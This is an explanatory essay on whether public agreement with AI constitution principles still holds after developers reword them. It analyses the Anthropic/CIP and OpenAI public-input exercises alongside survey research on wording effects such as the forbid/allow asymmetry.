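# Keeping Public Endorsements of AI Principles Valid When the Wording Changes

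## How the public is asked about AI values, and what can change afterwards

Developers of AI models write documents that set out how a model should behave, and some have asked the public what those documents should contain. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology, asked about 1,000 American adults. One statement that drew broad agreement was "AI should be respectful". *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) explains that the researchers changed this statement to "Choose the response that is most respectful" before training a model on it, because their training method takes instructions in that form.

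Agreement with the first sentence may not cover the second, even though the researchers meant the edit to be light and it is about as light as an edit can be. Two quite different replies can both satisfy "AI should be respectful," but an instruction to choose the "most respectful" reply allows only one. Suppose a user shows the model a business plan that is bound to lose money. One reply says so politely and plainly, while another is so deferential that the user might miss the bad news. Somebody who agreed that AI should be respectful could be content with either reply and could well prefer the plain one, but the reworded instruction selects the deferential one. Perhaps most of the 1,000 would have accepted the instruction as well, but the procedure gave them no chance to say so. Huang and colleagues themselves count this conversion among the potential threats to the claim that their principles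 represent the public's preferences.

### What a model constitution is and how it shapes training

A *model constitution* is a written set of principles that a developer uses to train an AI model or judge its behaviour. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution for Anthropic's model Claude, defines a constitution minimally as a document that describes "the intended values and behavior for an AI system". In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026), he says that the choice of word doesn't matter, and that "constitution" can mislead because such a document may work more like a guide to raising the model than a law it obeys.

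It is natural to picture the document sitting in front of every conversation as a set of instructions. Developers can use it that way, but Carlsmith thinks the more important use lies in creating and grading training data. Constitutional AI, the method behind the 2023 experiment, shows how a principle does this work. Its central part runs roughly as follows:

1. The model receives a prompt and produces two responses.
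2. A model acting as grader reads both responses together with one principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and picks one.
3. From a great many such choices, the developer trains a further model that scores how well any response fits the principles.
4. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, then adjusts the original model towards responses with high scores.

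These steps explain why the researchers used a superlative. The grader has to pick one of two responses, and "AI should be respectful" is no help when both are respectful.

Practice has since become more elaborate. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes how Claude itself uses the document to write conversations where the constitution might matter, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses, all for use in training. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic lists training on synthetic documents that fit the constitution, training on model answers to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning in a varied set of tasks. OpenAI ties its text less closely to training. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for human readers, and says that its models' training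 may lag behind the text. A sentence that the public approved can therefore pass through several further rounds of writing, some by a machine, before it affects what a model does.

### Votes on statements and rankings of responses

Developers have gathered public input in two main ways. The first is a vote on short statements. In the 2023 experiment, participants used Polis, an online platform where people agree, disagree or pass on statements and can add their own for others to vote on. The researchers preferred general statements such as "The AI should not do X" because participants found them clearer than instructions to a model.

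The other way is to show people examples. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries read prompts from imaginary users, ranked four possible replies to each and explained their choices. They did not review the Model Spec itself. Researchers, and in one variant a reasoning model, used the answers to work out which changes to the Spec would suit the participants better. Participants also rated and wrote criteria for a good reply to each prompt, which Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published as a dataset in *CoVal*. Each criterion is a piece of text, like a Polis statement, but it applies to only one prompt.

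A vote records agreement to an exact sentence, but the sentence is abstract, and it is easy to be in favour of respect. Ranking replies lets people see what they are choosing, but they have not agreed to any rule, so the ranking is only evidence that they would endorse one. A participant who puts a reply about universal basic income first may like its balance, its statistics or merely its length. OpenAI concedes that deciding whether judgments of single conversations support a general rule "is not an exact science", and that certainty would mean going back to people and asking them about the proposed change. It did not put its final proposals to the participants.

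### Public input at the end of 2026

The 2023 exercise was a research experiment. The team trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own, then compared the two. The Collective Intelligence Project wrote in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that this might be one of the first times members of the public had collectively and deliberately directed a large language model's behaviour.

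Anthropic published its present constitution on 21 January 2026. It runs to 84 pages, by the count of Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, and replaced a list of standalone principles with long explanations of what Anthropic wants and why. Staff wrote it with outside contributions, and Anthropic reports feedback from external experts and earlier Claude models but does not mention a public vote. The company has since surveyed Claude's users about their hopes and fears for AI, and its *Societal Impacts* page reports nearly 81,000 participants. In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, Anthropic also describes talks with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which it hopes might inform the constitution. All of this is consultation, and users who described their hopes for AI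 were not judging a written principle.

The change of format also makes public statements harder to trace. A reader can find the line in a list that came from a given statement, but in 84 pages of connected explanation, respect may appear in a dozen places, each qualified by the passages around it. According to its preface, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* is written mainly for Claude and favours "precision over accessibility". Anyone who wanted the general public to vote on its contents would probably have to paraphrase them first, so the wording would change before the vote instead of after it.

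OpenAI has gone further in connecting public input to the document it uses. It adopted some of the changes suggested by its 2025 survey, deferred others and rejected others. The company still controls the text. OpenAI says that any employee can propose an edit and that a broad group from different departments approves the final version. The survey's prompts covered principles from the February 2025 Model Spec, but OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, announces a version reorganised around five core values. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, compared the new version with an older one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He found many passages moved or reworded, "often piecemeal", and judged the whole to be similar in philosophy to its predecessor. That judgment is reassuring about the document as a whole, but it is less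 useful for checking whether people's approval of a particular rule still holds, because piecemeal rewording is easy to overlook.

Developers currently decide what to ask the public and what to do with the answers, but critics want the public to have a formal role. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier objects that no formal democratic oversight shaped Claude's constitution or its equivalents at other companies. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would spend three months learning about AI and then choose three complete constitutions. A developer would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts. Council members would judge the same document that developers train on, which would close much of the gap in the respectfulness case. Their choices would stand for two years, but a government body could reconvene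 them sooner if AI capabilities advanced beyond what the text covered. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of companies and governments, though it would consider the speed of AI development, not the values of models. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global deliberation to be central to international AI governance.

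### Terms for what happens to an agreement

Here, an *endorsement* is a particular person's recorded agreement with a particular text, given under particular conditions. The conditions matter because clicking "agree" after ten seconds is a different act from clicking it after three months of briefing. A *reworded principle* is a text that replaces, merges, generalises or translates the text people endorsed. An endorsement *carries over* when the person who gave it would also endorse the reworded principle. This is difficult to establish, mainly because the person has usually not said whether they would.

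Survey researchers have long used *split-ballot experiments* to study changes of wording. They give random halves of a sample different versions of a question. Because the assignment is random, they can attribute a difference in answers larger than sampling error to the version, and they call this difference a *wording effect*. If 90% of one half agreed that AI should be respectful, and 75% of the other half agreed that it should always choose the most respectful response, the wording effect would be 15 percentage points.

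A *framing effect* is a wording effect between versions that present the same facts or options in a different light. For example, "The model answers nine medical questions in ten" and "the model refuses one medical question in ten" can describe the same model. Someone who likes the model under the first description and dislikes it under the second has an opinion that depends on the presentation. The two sentences about respect differ in more than framing because they call for different behaviour, so a person may accept one and reject the other without contradicting themselves.

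A wording effect describes groups, so it can be zero even when some individuals' endorsements don't carry over to the new text. Suppose 80% of people agree with the old text and 80% with the new one, so that there is no wording effect. If 20% of people accept only the old text and another 20% only the new one, a quarter of those who endorsed the old text would reject its replacement.

### Three ways an endorsement can fail

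Some people who agree with a statement never held the view it expresses, so even a faithful rewording has no view of theirs to preserve. Huang and colleagues ran into something similar when they piloted their survey. The data had problems, which they do not specify, even after they tried to educate participants about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images on request. They responded by screening out people who had neither read news about the technology nor discussed it with family and friends. This kind of screening catches the plainest cases, but a person can have read an article about chatbots without ever having wondered whether a chatbot should put respect before frankness. In pilots without example statements, participants were also often confused and proposed rules outside the scope of the exercise.

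Other people did hold the view, but the new text has a different meaning. The superlative in "most respectful" is a mild example, and the CoVal data contain a stronger one. In one prompt, an imaginary manager thinks women are too emotional for leadership and wants to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The participants' criteria for a good reply included "Avoid endorsing or repeating sexist stereotypes" and a request for a neutral tone that does not scold. With the help of a language model and human reviewers, Hitzig and colleagues then rewrote and merged the criteria into a short core list, where the closest line is "Challenge sexist stereotypes". A reply can avoid repeating a stereotype without challenging it, and a participant who wanted neutrality may have wanted just that. Other participants had asked for a clear moral objection, so the merged line might still suit the group as a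 whole, but it does not follow that each person's endorsement applies to the new wording.

People can also change their minds about a principle whose wording has stayed the same. OpenAI lists as a limit of its survey that the methods do not capture how principles shift over time. Sometimes the technology has changed. Participants in 2023 were giving rules to a chatbot, and one statement they were shown was that the AI should be as helpful to the user as possible. The Model Spec now has rules for autonomous agents, which carry out tasks on their own. A person may want a chatbot to be as helpful as possible but want more caution from a system that can spend money. It is debatable whether that person has changed their mind or is answering a different question, but either way the developer holds a record of agreement that the person would no longer give.

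All three failures look alike because in each, a person who once agreed does not agree with the text now in use. The simplest way to begin to tell them apart is to ask the original question again alongside the new one. If a participant still accepts "AI should be respectful" but rejects "Choose the response that is most respectful", the rewording is the likely cause. If the participant rejects both, the cause is something else, and repeating the questions over time can help to identify it. Answers that flip back and forth within a few weeks suggest that the participant never had much of a view, while a steady answer that later shifts and stays shifted suggests a change of mind. A developer can make these comparisons only if it has kept the exact words that people first saw.

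## How answers become written rules for a model

Two developers have published enough detail for outsiders to trace the wording from the public's answers to the finished rules. In the 2023 Collective Constitutional AI experiment, participants voted on sentences, and researchers then edited the winning ones. In OpenAI's 2025 survey, participants ranked replies, and OpenAI's staff and models then wrote the rules. The wording changed at several points in both exercises, usually for innocent reasons.

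### From a submission to a vote

Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, the invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by principles Anthropic already used. Participants could add their own statements after casting 30 votes, and they submitted 1,127.

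Only 275 statements remained after moderation. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything irrelevant, including requests that training on principles could not fulfil. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a chatbot in 2023 had no means of reporting anything. Where they could, they reworded statements instead of deleting them, which was the first change to the text. "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users."

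The repair fixes the grammar but also narrows the rule. The original had no object, so it covered harassment of anyone, while the new sentence leaves out people who are not using the model, such as a colleague about whom a user wants a lewd message written. This edit does less harm to the endorsement than later ones because the researchers repaired statements before putting them to the vote, so voters presumably saw and agreed to the repaired sentence. The person who submitted the original lost the broader rule they had proposed.

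Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34 per person, but that is the number of votes per submitted statement.) Spread evenly over the 275 surviving statements, that would be roughly 139 votes per statement, so most of the 1,002 participants never saw a given statement. If statements are shown at random, 139 votes give a reasonable estimate of how everyone would have voted. But people endorse a statement only by voting for it themselves, and only a hundred or so did that for a typical principle in the public's constitution.

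### Choosing statements by group-aware consensus

The researchers kept the statements with the highest *group-aware consensus*, a score designed to stop a large group from simply outvoting a small one. They first sorted participants into opinion groups with the standard method of Polis, the voting platform. Principal components analysis reduced each person's votes to a point on a plane, and a clustering algorithm gathered neighbouring points. It found two groups. The score of a statement s is

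GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), multiplied over all groups g,

where P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group g votes "agree" on s. With two groups, the score is one group's rate of agreement times the other's. If 95% of one group and 90% of the other agree, the score is 0.855. If everybody in a large group agrees and only half of a small one does, the score is 0.5, however small the second group is. A participant who passes lowers the score just as one who disagrees does. Scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

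The team set the cut-off at 0.723 by counting the separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, which came to 95, and going down the ranked list of public statements until those also yielded 95. It had not adapted its training algorithms to the new document and thought a constitution of similar length and density was more likely to work. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point for the threshold. The level of public support a statement needed therefore depended on the length of a company document, and a shorter document would have raised it. A statement that 85% of each group supported would score 0.7225 and miss the cut-off, so a slight change in the votes or in the statement's wording could decide whether it became a rule.

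The score also favours abstract statements, which can more easily appeal to both groups. One statement put the common good above individual preferences and rights, and another put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed for lack of consensus between the groups, while "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" is in the final constitution. Huang and colleagues warn that people may agree on a high-level principle but disagree about how to apply it, and such principles leave the most discretion to whoever rewrites them.

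### Merging what people had voted on separately

After selecting statements, the researchers merged those that overlapped, so that an idea would not gain weight just because several people had submitted it. Three of them worked independently, then resolved their differences by consensus. For example, they merged "AI should assist users with their questions, providing thoughtful and truthful answers" with "The AI should work to help us with information in an honest manner." Under the new statement, the AI should provide help and information "in the most thoughtful, truthful and honest manner".

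Probably few people would object to the combination, but the word "most" is new, and participants voted only on the two older sentences. Largely different people may have voted on each.

Other mergers lost content. One statement was that the AI should "show concern for all but not try to inject its opinion", and should always stick with facts. When the researchers combined it with a similar statement about proven facts, they kept the preference for facts over opinion but dropped the concern for all. Another statement was that the AI should not have "the ambition to rule or lead humans". In the merged version, the AI should never control, rule or lead humans "or try to do so", and the principle used in training favours the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". The original statement was about the AI's ambition, but the training principle covers only the outcome.

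A merger can also widen a rule. One of the statements on objectivity concerned "both sides of the political spectrum". The researchers merged it with two broader statements, and the resulting principle covers "all sides of a situation". Someone who wants balance on taxes may not want it on whether the moon landings happened. The wider wording caused no visible problem when the researchers asked the trained model whether the moon landing was faked. The model answered no and cited the evidence, perhaps because other principles required it to keep to facts.

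Readers can reconstruct all of this because the team published its data and a table of its mergers. The table has at least one error: the row on diversity repeats the two statements from the row on asking for clarification, so it doesn't show which three statements were merged into the principle about accepting people of different races, ages and religions. This is a small error in an appendix, but without the correct row nobody can compare that principle with what people approved.

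### How a prohibition becomes a comparison

Participants had voted on general statements about what the AI should or should not do. In the last edit, the researchers rewrote every statement as "Choose the response that…" so that the grader, the model that picks between two responses, could apply it. Prohibitions usually became instructions to choose the response that does *least* of the forbidden thing. Of the 75 principles in the public constitution, 28 have this form, counting one that uses "less".

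For a statement such as "The AI should never provide misinformation", the effect of the new form depends on which two responses the grader is comparing.

- If one response contains misinformation and the other doesn't, the ban and the comparison favour the same response.
- If both contain misinformation, the ban condemns both, but the comparison still picks a winner. The less misleading response earns credit in training although it breaks the rule that people endorsed.
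- If neither contains any, the ban has nothing more to settle, but the comparison may still favour whichever response seems further from the forbidden thing.

The second case is probably less serious than it looks, because over many comparisons, a preference for the less misleading response pushes a model towards fewer falsehoods, which is what the voters wanted. The third case can lead to behaviour the voters may not have wanted. Huang and colleagues asked their two models for a very scary story about death. The model trained on Anthropic's principles told one. The model trained on the public's principles declined, and the researchers connect this with the principle "Choose the response that is least scary." This is only one exchange, and the two constitutions differ in many other ways. But someone can easily agree that an AI shouldn't be frightening and still want a ghost story when they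 ask for one.

The researchers kept two outright bans. One principle favours the response that most discourages self-harm and adds "Do NOT choose responses that show users how to harm themselves." The other adds a similar ban on advice about unlawful acts. Even these cannot fully work as bans when the grader must pick between two responses that both break the rule.

Some translations changed a statement's meaning as well as its force. The one about misinformation became "Choose the response that is least intended to provide misinformation." The original covers honest mistakes, but the new principle arguably doesn't, because nobody intends them. The statement on sexual harassment, already narrowed once, ended as a preference for the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users", which shifted the focus from what the AI does to how users see it. Both phrases have counterparts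 in Anthropic's own constitution, which has one principle beginning "least intended to" and several with "least likely to be viewed as". The researchers may have reused wording they knew worked in training.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the selection rule, the mergers and the translation all gave the researchers room for choice, and that each affects how far the principles "validly represent" the public's preferences. To limit their own influence, they used a numerical score to select statements, had several people merge them independently, and altered the wording as little as the template allowed. These are sensible precautions against one editor's quirks, but they are weaker against a bias that the editors share. Three researchers who need the same template may well agree on a sentence that a participant would reject. The team also had no direct measure of whether the trained model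 follows its principles, so it could not tell whether a change of wording mattered.

### OpenAI's survey and the Model Spec Ranker

In hindsight, Huang and colleagues thought they could have shown participants examples of model behaviour to connect abstract principles with results. OpenAI's survey, published in August 2025, relied on such examples. Each participant worked through 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four replies to each. Participants never reviewed the Model Spec, so their approval or disapproval of it had to be based on something else.

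OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that read the Spec and ranked the same four replies by how well they complied with it. OpenAI then compared each person's ranking with the Ranker's. With GPT-5 Thinking as the Ranker, the two agreed about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

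The 80% figure compares people's preferences with one model's reading of the Model Spec, so it does not show 80% support for the Spec itself. OpenAI concedes that the text permits several readings. For example, the line that the model should "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" could lead to different rankings depending on who interprets it. The Ranker had also been trained earlier on data about human preferences, which OpenAI thinks probably influenced how it applied the Spec. If it ranked a warm, well-organised reply first partly because people tend to like such replies, its ranking would match the participants', but the Spec would explain little of the match.

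### Two ways to infer a rule

OpenAI concentrated on the largest disagreements and tried two methods of turning them into new text. In the automated method, a reasoning model examined the rankings and the reasons people gave, then drafted changes to the Spec. The Ranker ranked the replies again under each amended text, and drafts that brought its rankings closer to the participants' moved to the next stage. The drafting model produced much the same proposals whether it received large batches of conversations or one conversation at a time.

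This tests a new wording thoroughly, but with a model rather than with people. A phrase can succeed because the Ranker happens to interpret it in a way that produces matching rankings, even if the people who gave the original rankings would read it differently. OpenAI notes that the results may change with the underlying model.

In the other method, a researcher read the participants' preferences as a whole and wrote proposed changes. A reasoning model then judged whether the participants' written reasons supported, contradicted or did not address the intent behind each change. This is closer to asking the participants, but it checks only the intent, so two rules with the same purpose but different wording would pass equally well.

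The researcher did catch things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the model to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a similar rule that the model should give a supportive, safety-oriented response when context strongly suggests a credible risk, "even if suicidal or self-injurious intent is not stated explicitly". The Spec does not credit the survey for the rule, so the connection is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is real, the rule extends well beyond the evidence, since participants judged replies to particular people in distress and the rule applies to anyone who might be in distress. Few participants would probably object to that in this case.

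Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. Any reasons not given in English also had to be translated before they could support a rule in English, even if a researcher or model did this only implicitly while reading them.

### Clarifications and changes of principle

OpenAI sorted the resulting proposals into two kinds. A proposal is a *clarification* if the behaviour participants wanted already fits the Spec's principles but the text can be read another way. It is a *change-of-principles* if participants wanted something the principles do not support. The distinction matters because calling a change a clarification suggests that nobody needs to be asked about it.

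Whether a proposed edit is a clarification or a new rule depends on what the old text was supposed to mean. OpenAI's reviewers could consult what the company calls the "gold-standard intended interpretation". Members of the public have only the words, so they can see a new rule in an edit that its author considers a clarification.

The adopted edit on political content is one example. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), in which a company that sells AI services summarizes the announcement, reproduces both versions. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of an individual or demographic group to manipulate them. The new text begins "Political content crafted for an unspecified or broad audience is allowed", keeps the condition about manipulation, and adds that the rule applies whatever the topic or subject, including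 a specific politician, party or campaign. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also describes the edit as a clarification.

Perhaps OpenAI had always meant "general" to describe the audience. But a reader could reasonably have taken it to describe the content, so that an essay in favour of lower taxes was allowed and an advertisement for a particular candidate was not. Under that reading, the new text allows candidate advertisements that the old one prohibited. The survey cannot show which reading participants would have preferred in writing, because they had read neither version.

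OpenAI declined to adopt two other proposals for the time being. Many participants wanted political content more closely tailored to its audience, which the company rejected because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. By OwnYourAI's account, this matched OpenAI's stated intentions, but the company wanted to do more research and product work first. The October Model Spec still barred erotica, with exceptions such as scientific and artistic contexts. OpenAI points out that participants judged replies in isolation and did not have to weigh erotica against children's safety or emotional reliance. This is a fair reason to be equally cautious about the preferences OpenAI turned down and those it adopted.

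The research team reworded the proposals again by hand during internal review. OpenAI later wrote, in its 2026 account of the Spec, that "a lot of Model Spec-writing is really translation", meaning that it makes existing work simpler and more consistent without losing the intent. In this case, part of the intent was the participants', and OpenAI acknowledges that its interpretation may not perfectly match what they meant because it did not validate the final proposals with them.

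The omission was avoidable. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes earlier pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules as well as model behaviour. 685 of the participants in the 2025 survey also came back for a later study, but OpenAI asked them to rank more replies.

### What the CoVal rubrics record

That later study tested CoVal, the dataset that Hitzig and colleagues drew from the same survey and published in January 2026. CoVal records part of what a ranking leaves out. After ranking the replies to a prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to +10. The sign showed whether a reply should do what the criterion described or avoid it, and the size showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. The criteria for a prompt form a *rubric*, a list for grading replies.

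A written-in criterion has only one endorser because it was never shown to anyone else. The full version of the dataset keeps these criteria alongside the widely rated ones, and the scoring rule gives them considerable weight. Each criterion a reply meets contributes its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated +4 on average contributes 4 × 2 = 8, while one that a single participant wrote and rated +10 contributes 10.

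After cleaning, the full version holds about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, with spelling mistakes left in. The core version keeps at most four per prompt. To make it, a language model and human reviewers turned every criterion into a positive instruction, merged those that said the same thing, and selected the most highly rated ones that were compatible with each other. For a prompt about universal basic income, participants had given a negative rating to "The model hints that those less-well off are lazy." The core version has "Do not imply that people who are less well off are lazy." This keeps the meaning but loses the strength of the rating, since mild dislike and loathing would both become a flat "do not", though mild dislikes seldom reach the core version because it favours high ratings. Collective Constitutional AI made the opposite kind of change, turning a flat ban into a matter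 of degree.

A merger on the same prompt is more doubtful. One criterion was that the reply should "explicitly discuss the possibility that UBI reduces work incentives" and take it seriously. Another was to consider a smaller payment, enough to prevent hunger but not to cover every bill, so that people would still have a reason to work. The merged criterion covers effects on work, "including how subsistence-level UBI designs can preserve incentives". It therefore adds an answer to an objection that someone wanted taken seriously.

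Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the rubrics still reflected people's preferences. They showed three replies to each of a series of prompts to 982 raters (685 returning and 297 new). One reply had ranked highest in the original survey, and the other two were new rewrites of it, only one of which drew on the rubric. Raters preferred the reply with the higher rubric score in a little over 60% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers combined the raters' rankings into one ranking per prompt, the full rubrics matched it on 75% of pairs and the core rubrics on 76%.

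So the heavily edited text predicted which replies a crowd would prefer almost as well as the original. This is the best evidence from either exercise that a reworded text can serve the same purpose as the original. However, the raters judged only the replies and did not say whether they accepted the new criteria. Two rubrics can also rank three replies in the same order but disagree about a fourth.

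### Kinds of rewording

The edits in these exercises fall into six kinds, and a single edit can belong to more than one.

| Kind of rewording | What changes | Example | What people had judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Grammar or clarity, sometimes scope as well | "Never sexually harass" gains a subject and an object, "users" (Huang and colleagues) | Probably the corrected text, since correction came before the vote |
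| Merger | Several statements become one | Thoughtful and truthful answers, joined to honest information (Huang and colleagues) | Each statement separately |
| Change of force | A ban becomes a comparison, or a degree of dislike becomes a ban | "Never provide misinformation" becomes "least intended to provide misinformation" (Huang and colleagues) | The statement in its original strength |
| Generalisation | The rule covers more cases | Both sides in politics become all sides of any situation (Huang and colleagues) | The narrower statement, though some had also voted on a broad one |
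| Inference from examples | Somebody writes a rule to fit people's choices | Rankings of replies become proposed edits to the Model Spec (OpenAI) | Replies to particular prompts, and no rule |
| Translation between languages | The language, and possibly shades of meaning | Reasons in a participant's native language support a rule in English (OpenAI) | English replies, which they explained in their own words |

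## What split-ballot experiments found about wording

Neither Anthropic's researchers nor OpenAI's tested how their edits would have changed the public's answers. Survey researchers have run such tests since the early 1940s, mostly on political questions, and some of the edits they tried were as slight as changing "respectful" to "most respectful". A few of these slight edits moved answers by 20 percentage points or more and others had no effect, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to how much it will change answers.

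To answer a survey question, a person has to understand it, recall relevant information, form a judgment, and fit that judgment to the available answers. Wording can interfere at each step. Which step it affects can matter more than how many percentage points the results shifted when judging whether an endorsement carries over to a new wording, because people can choose a different answer while holding the same judgment.

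### Forbidding and not allowing

In 1941, Donald Rugg published an experiment in which half of an American sample answered the question "Do you think the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy?" The other half answered the same question with "allow" in place of "forbid". The CBS News pollster Kathy Frankovic recounts in *Forbid Or Allow?* that 54% would forbid such speeches but 75% would not allow them, although the two positions are logically the same.

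Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found the gap again in the United States in the 1970s, and other researchers found it in West Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. In New Zealand in 1989, 13% agreed that the law should allow public speeches promoting racism, while 31% disagreed that the law should forbid them. In an American survey of the same year, 19% wanted the law to forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32% said that it should not allow them. But another item from that year, about a speech by an admitted communist, showed almost no difference, with 34% for forbidding it and 35% for not allowing it. Bregje Holleman, who studies language at Utrecht University, combined all the forbid/allow research since 1940 in *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010). The average effect was large, but its size varied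 too much for Rugg's 21 points to be used as a standard correction for new questions.

Hans Hippler and Norbert Schwarz thought the gap came from people who don't much care. Someone who is indifferent to a speech wants neither to forbid it nor to endorse it, and so answers no to both questions. That "no" counts as tolerance if the question was about forbidding the speech, but as intolerance if it was about allowing it. Their *Not forbidding isn't allowing* presents four experiments with 1,008 German adults that support this explanation.

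*The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (Holleman, 1999) found in two experiments, one on environmental issues and one on ethnic groups, that "forbid" and "allow" questions measure the same attitude, but that people express it differently on the answer scale. *Answering attitudinal questions* (Chessa and Holleman, 2007) modelled reaction times as well as answers and traced the gap to a higher threshold for "forbid" answers. Ten further experiments in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (Holleman, 2006) showed that extreme connotations, such as the harshness of "forbid", explain only part of the effect. Answers to "allow" questions also have a vaguer meaning, since one person who says yes may be granting permission while another may be expressing something closer to approval.

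This effect can arise with any principle about what a model may or may not do, including the Model Spec's rule that political content for a broad audience "is allowed". Suppose a survey asks "Should the model be allowed to write campaign advertisements?" and most people answer no. The developer can't infer that most people want a ban, because some of them would have said no to a ban too. If "allow" and "forbid" questions measure the same attitude, as Holleman's findings suggest, people who firmly object would probably do so under either wording, and people near the middle are the most likely to change their answer.

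### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

Interviewers for the General Social Survey, run by the research institute NORC at the University of Chicago, ask Americans whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on a list of problems. Since 1984 they have randomly assigned respondents to hear different names for some items. Smith (2006) describes the first round, in which each of three versions went to a random third of the sample.

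The most famous pair of wordings is "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". According to Smith and Son (2019), in *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018*, 18.9% of respondents in 1985 thought the country spent too little on welfare, and 65.8% thought it spent too little on assistance to the poor. In 2018 the figures were 23.6% and 73.2%. The gap was between 39 and 50 points in every survey from 1984 to 2018. The wording affected more than one kind of respondent. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) covers 20,783 respondents from 1986 to 2010 and counts the opposite answer, that the country spends too much. The wording effect was significant in subgroups as small as a fifth of the sample.

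Support under both names fell between 1991 and 1996 and had roughly recovered by 2018, so either name would work for tracking changes over time. But a developer deciding whether a principle has enough support needs to know the level of support, which is a quarter of the public under one name and three-quarters under the other.

In the 1980s, Tom Smith, one of the survey's directors, looked for the reason in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*. Smith first compared surveys by several organisations going back to 1968 and found that support for helping the poor was on average 39 points higher than support for welfare. Smith then tested the common explanation that "welfare" is a code word for race. People with more tolerant racial attitudes did favour more spending, but the association was about as strong for "the poor" as for "welfare", so it could not explain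 the difference. But in most years, people who opposed more spending on welfare were more likely to think their taxes were too high, while people who opposed more spending on the poor were, if anything, less likely to. Smith concluded that "welfare" also brings waste and bureaucracy to mind. The evidence about waste is indirect, because the survey had no direct questions on government waste.

Other pairs on the list suggest a second cause. In 2018, 54.7% thought the country spent too little on "solving the problems of the big cities", but only 21.7% thought so of "assistance to big cities". Similarly, 69.3% thought it spent too little on "halting the rising crime rate", compared with 54.0% for "law enforcement". Smith and Son explain that people prefer wording that promises a result. A principle for an AI model can also promise a result ("The AI should protect people from misinformation")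 or name a means ("The AI should refuse to repeat claims it cannot verify"). The first will probably attract more votes. A drafter who later changes it to the second, perhaps because a model can follow it more easily, would replace a popular aim with a means that people might like much less.

In June 2024, YouGov surveyed 1,105 American adults, using "government welfare" in every question for one half and "government assistance" for the other. It found no significant difference between the halves. With about 550 people in each, the survey could have missed a small effect, but hardly one of 40 points. Unlike the older questions, YouGov's named the same recipients in both versions. A majority (56%, with the two halves combined) thought that the government provides too little to people who are poor. The older gap may therefore owe less to the word "welfare" than to mentioning the poor in one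 version and only a programme in the other. If so, a drafter should worry about removing mentions of the people a principle is meant to help, as well as about loaded words.

### Agreeing with a statement and choosing between two

In one of Schuman and Presser's experiments, half the sample agreed or disagreed with the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. The other half responded to the statement that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. Anyone who agrees with the first statement should disagree with the second, so the two percentages should match, but 59.6% agreed with the first and only 43.2% disagreed with the second (Kalton and Schuman, 1982, *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*).

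The likely cause is *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites survey researcher Jon Krosnick's estimate of around 10% for the effect. People may agree out of politeness, since disagreeing can feel like contradicting whoever wrote the questionnaire.

Acquiescence matters here because people on Polis vote by agreeing or disagreeing with statements. It probably raises agreement with some statements more than others. An equal increase would have done little harm to the 2023 experiment, in which only a statement's rank mattered. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, found that switching between agree/disagree statements and forced choices can change how answers relate to education. A voter may also agree both that the AI should put safety first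 and that it should put the user's wishes first. Whoever merges those two statements has to decide which takes priority, because the votes don't settle it.

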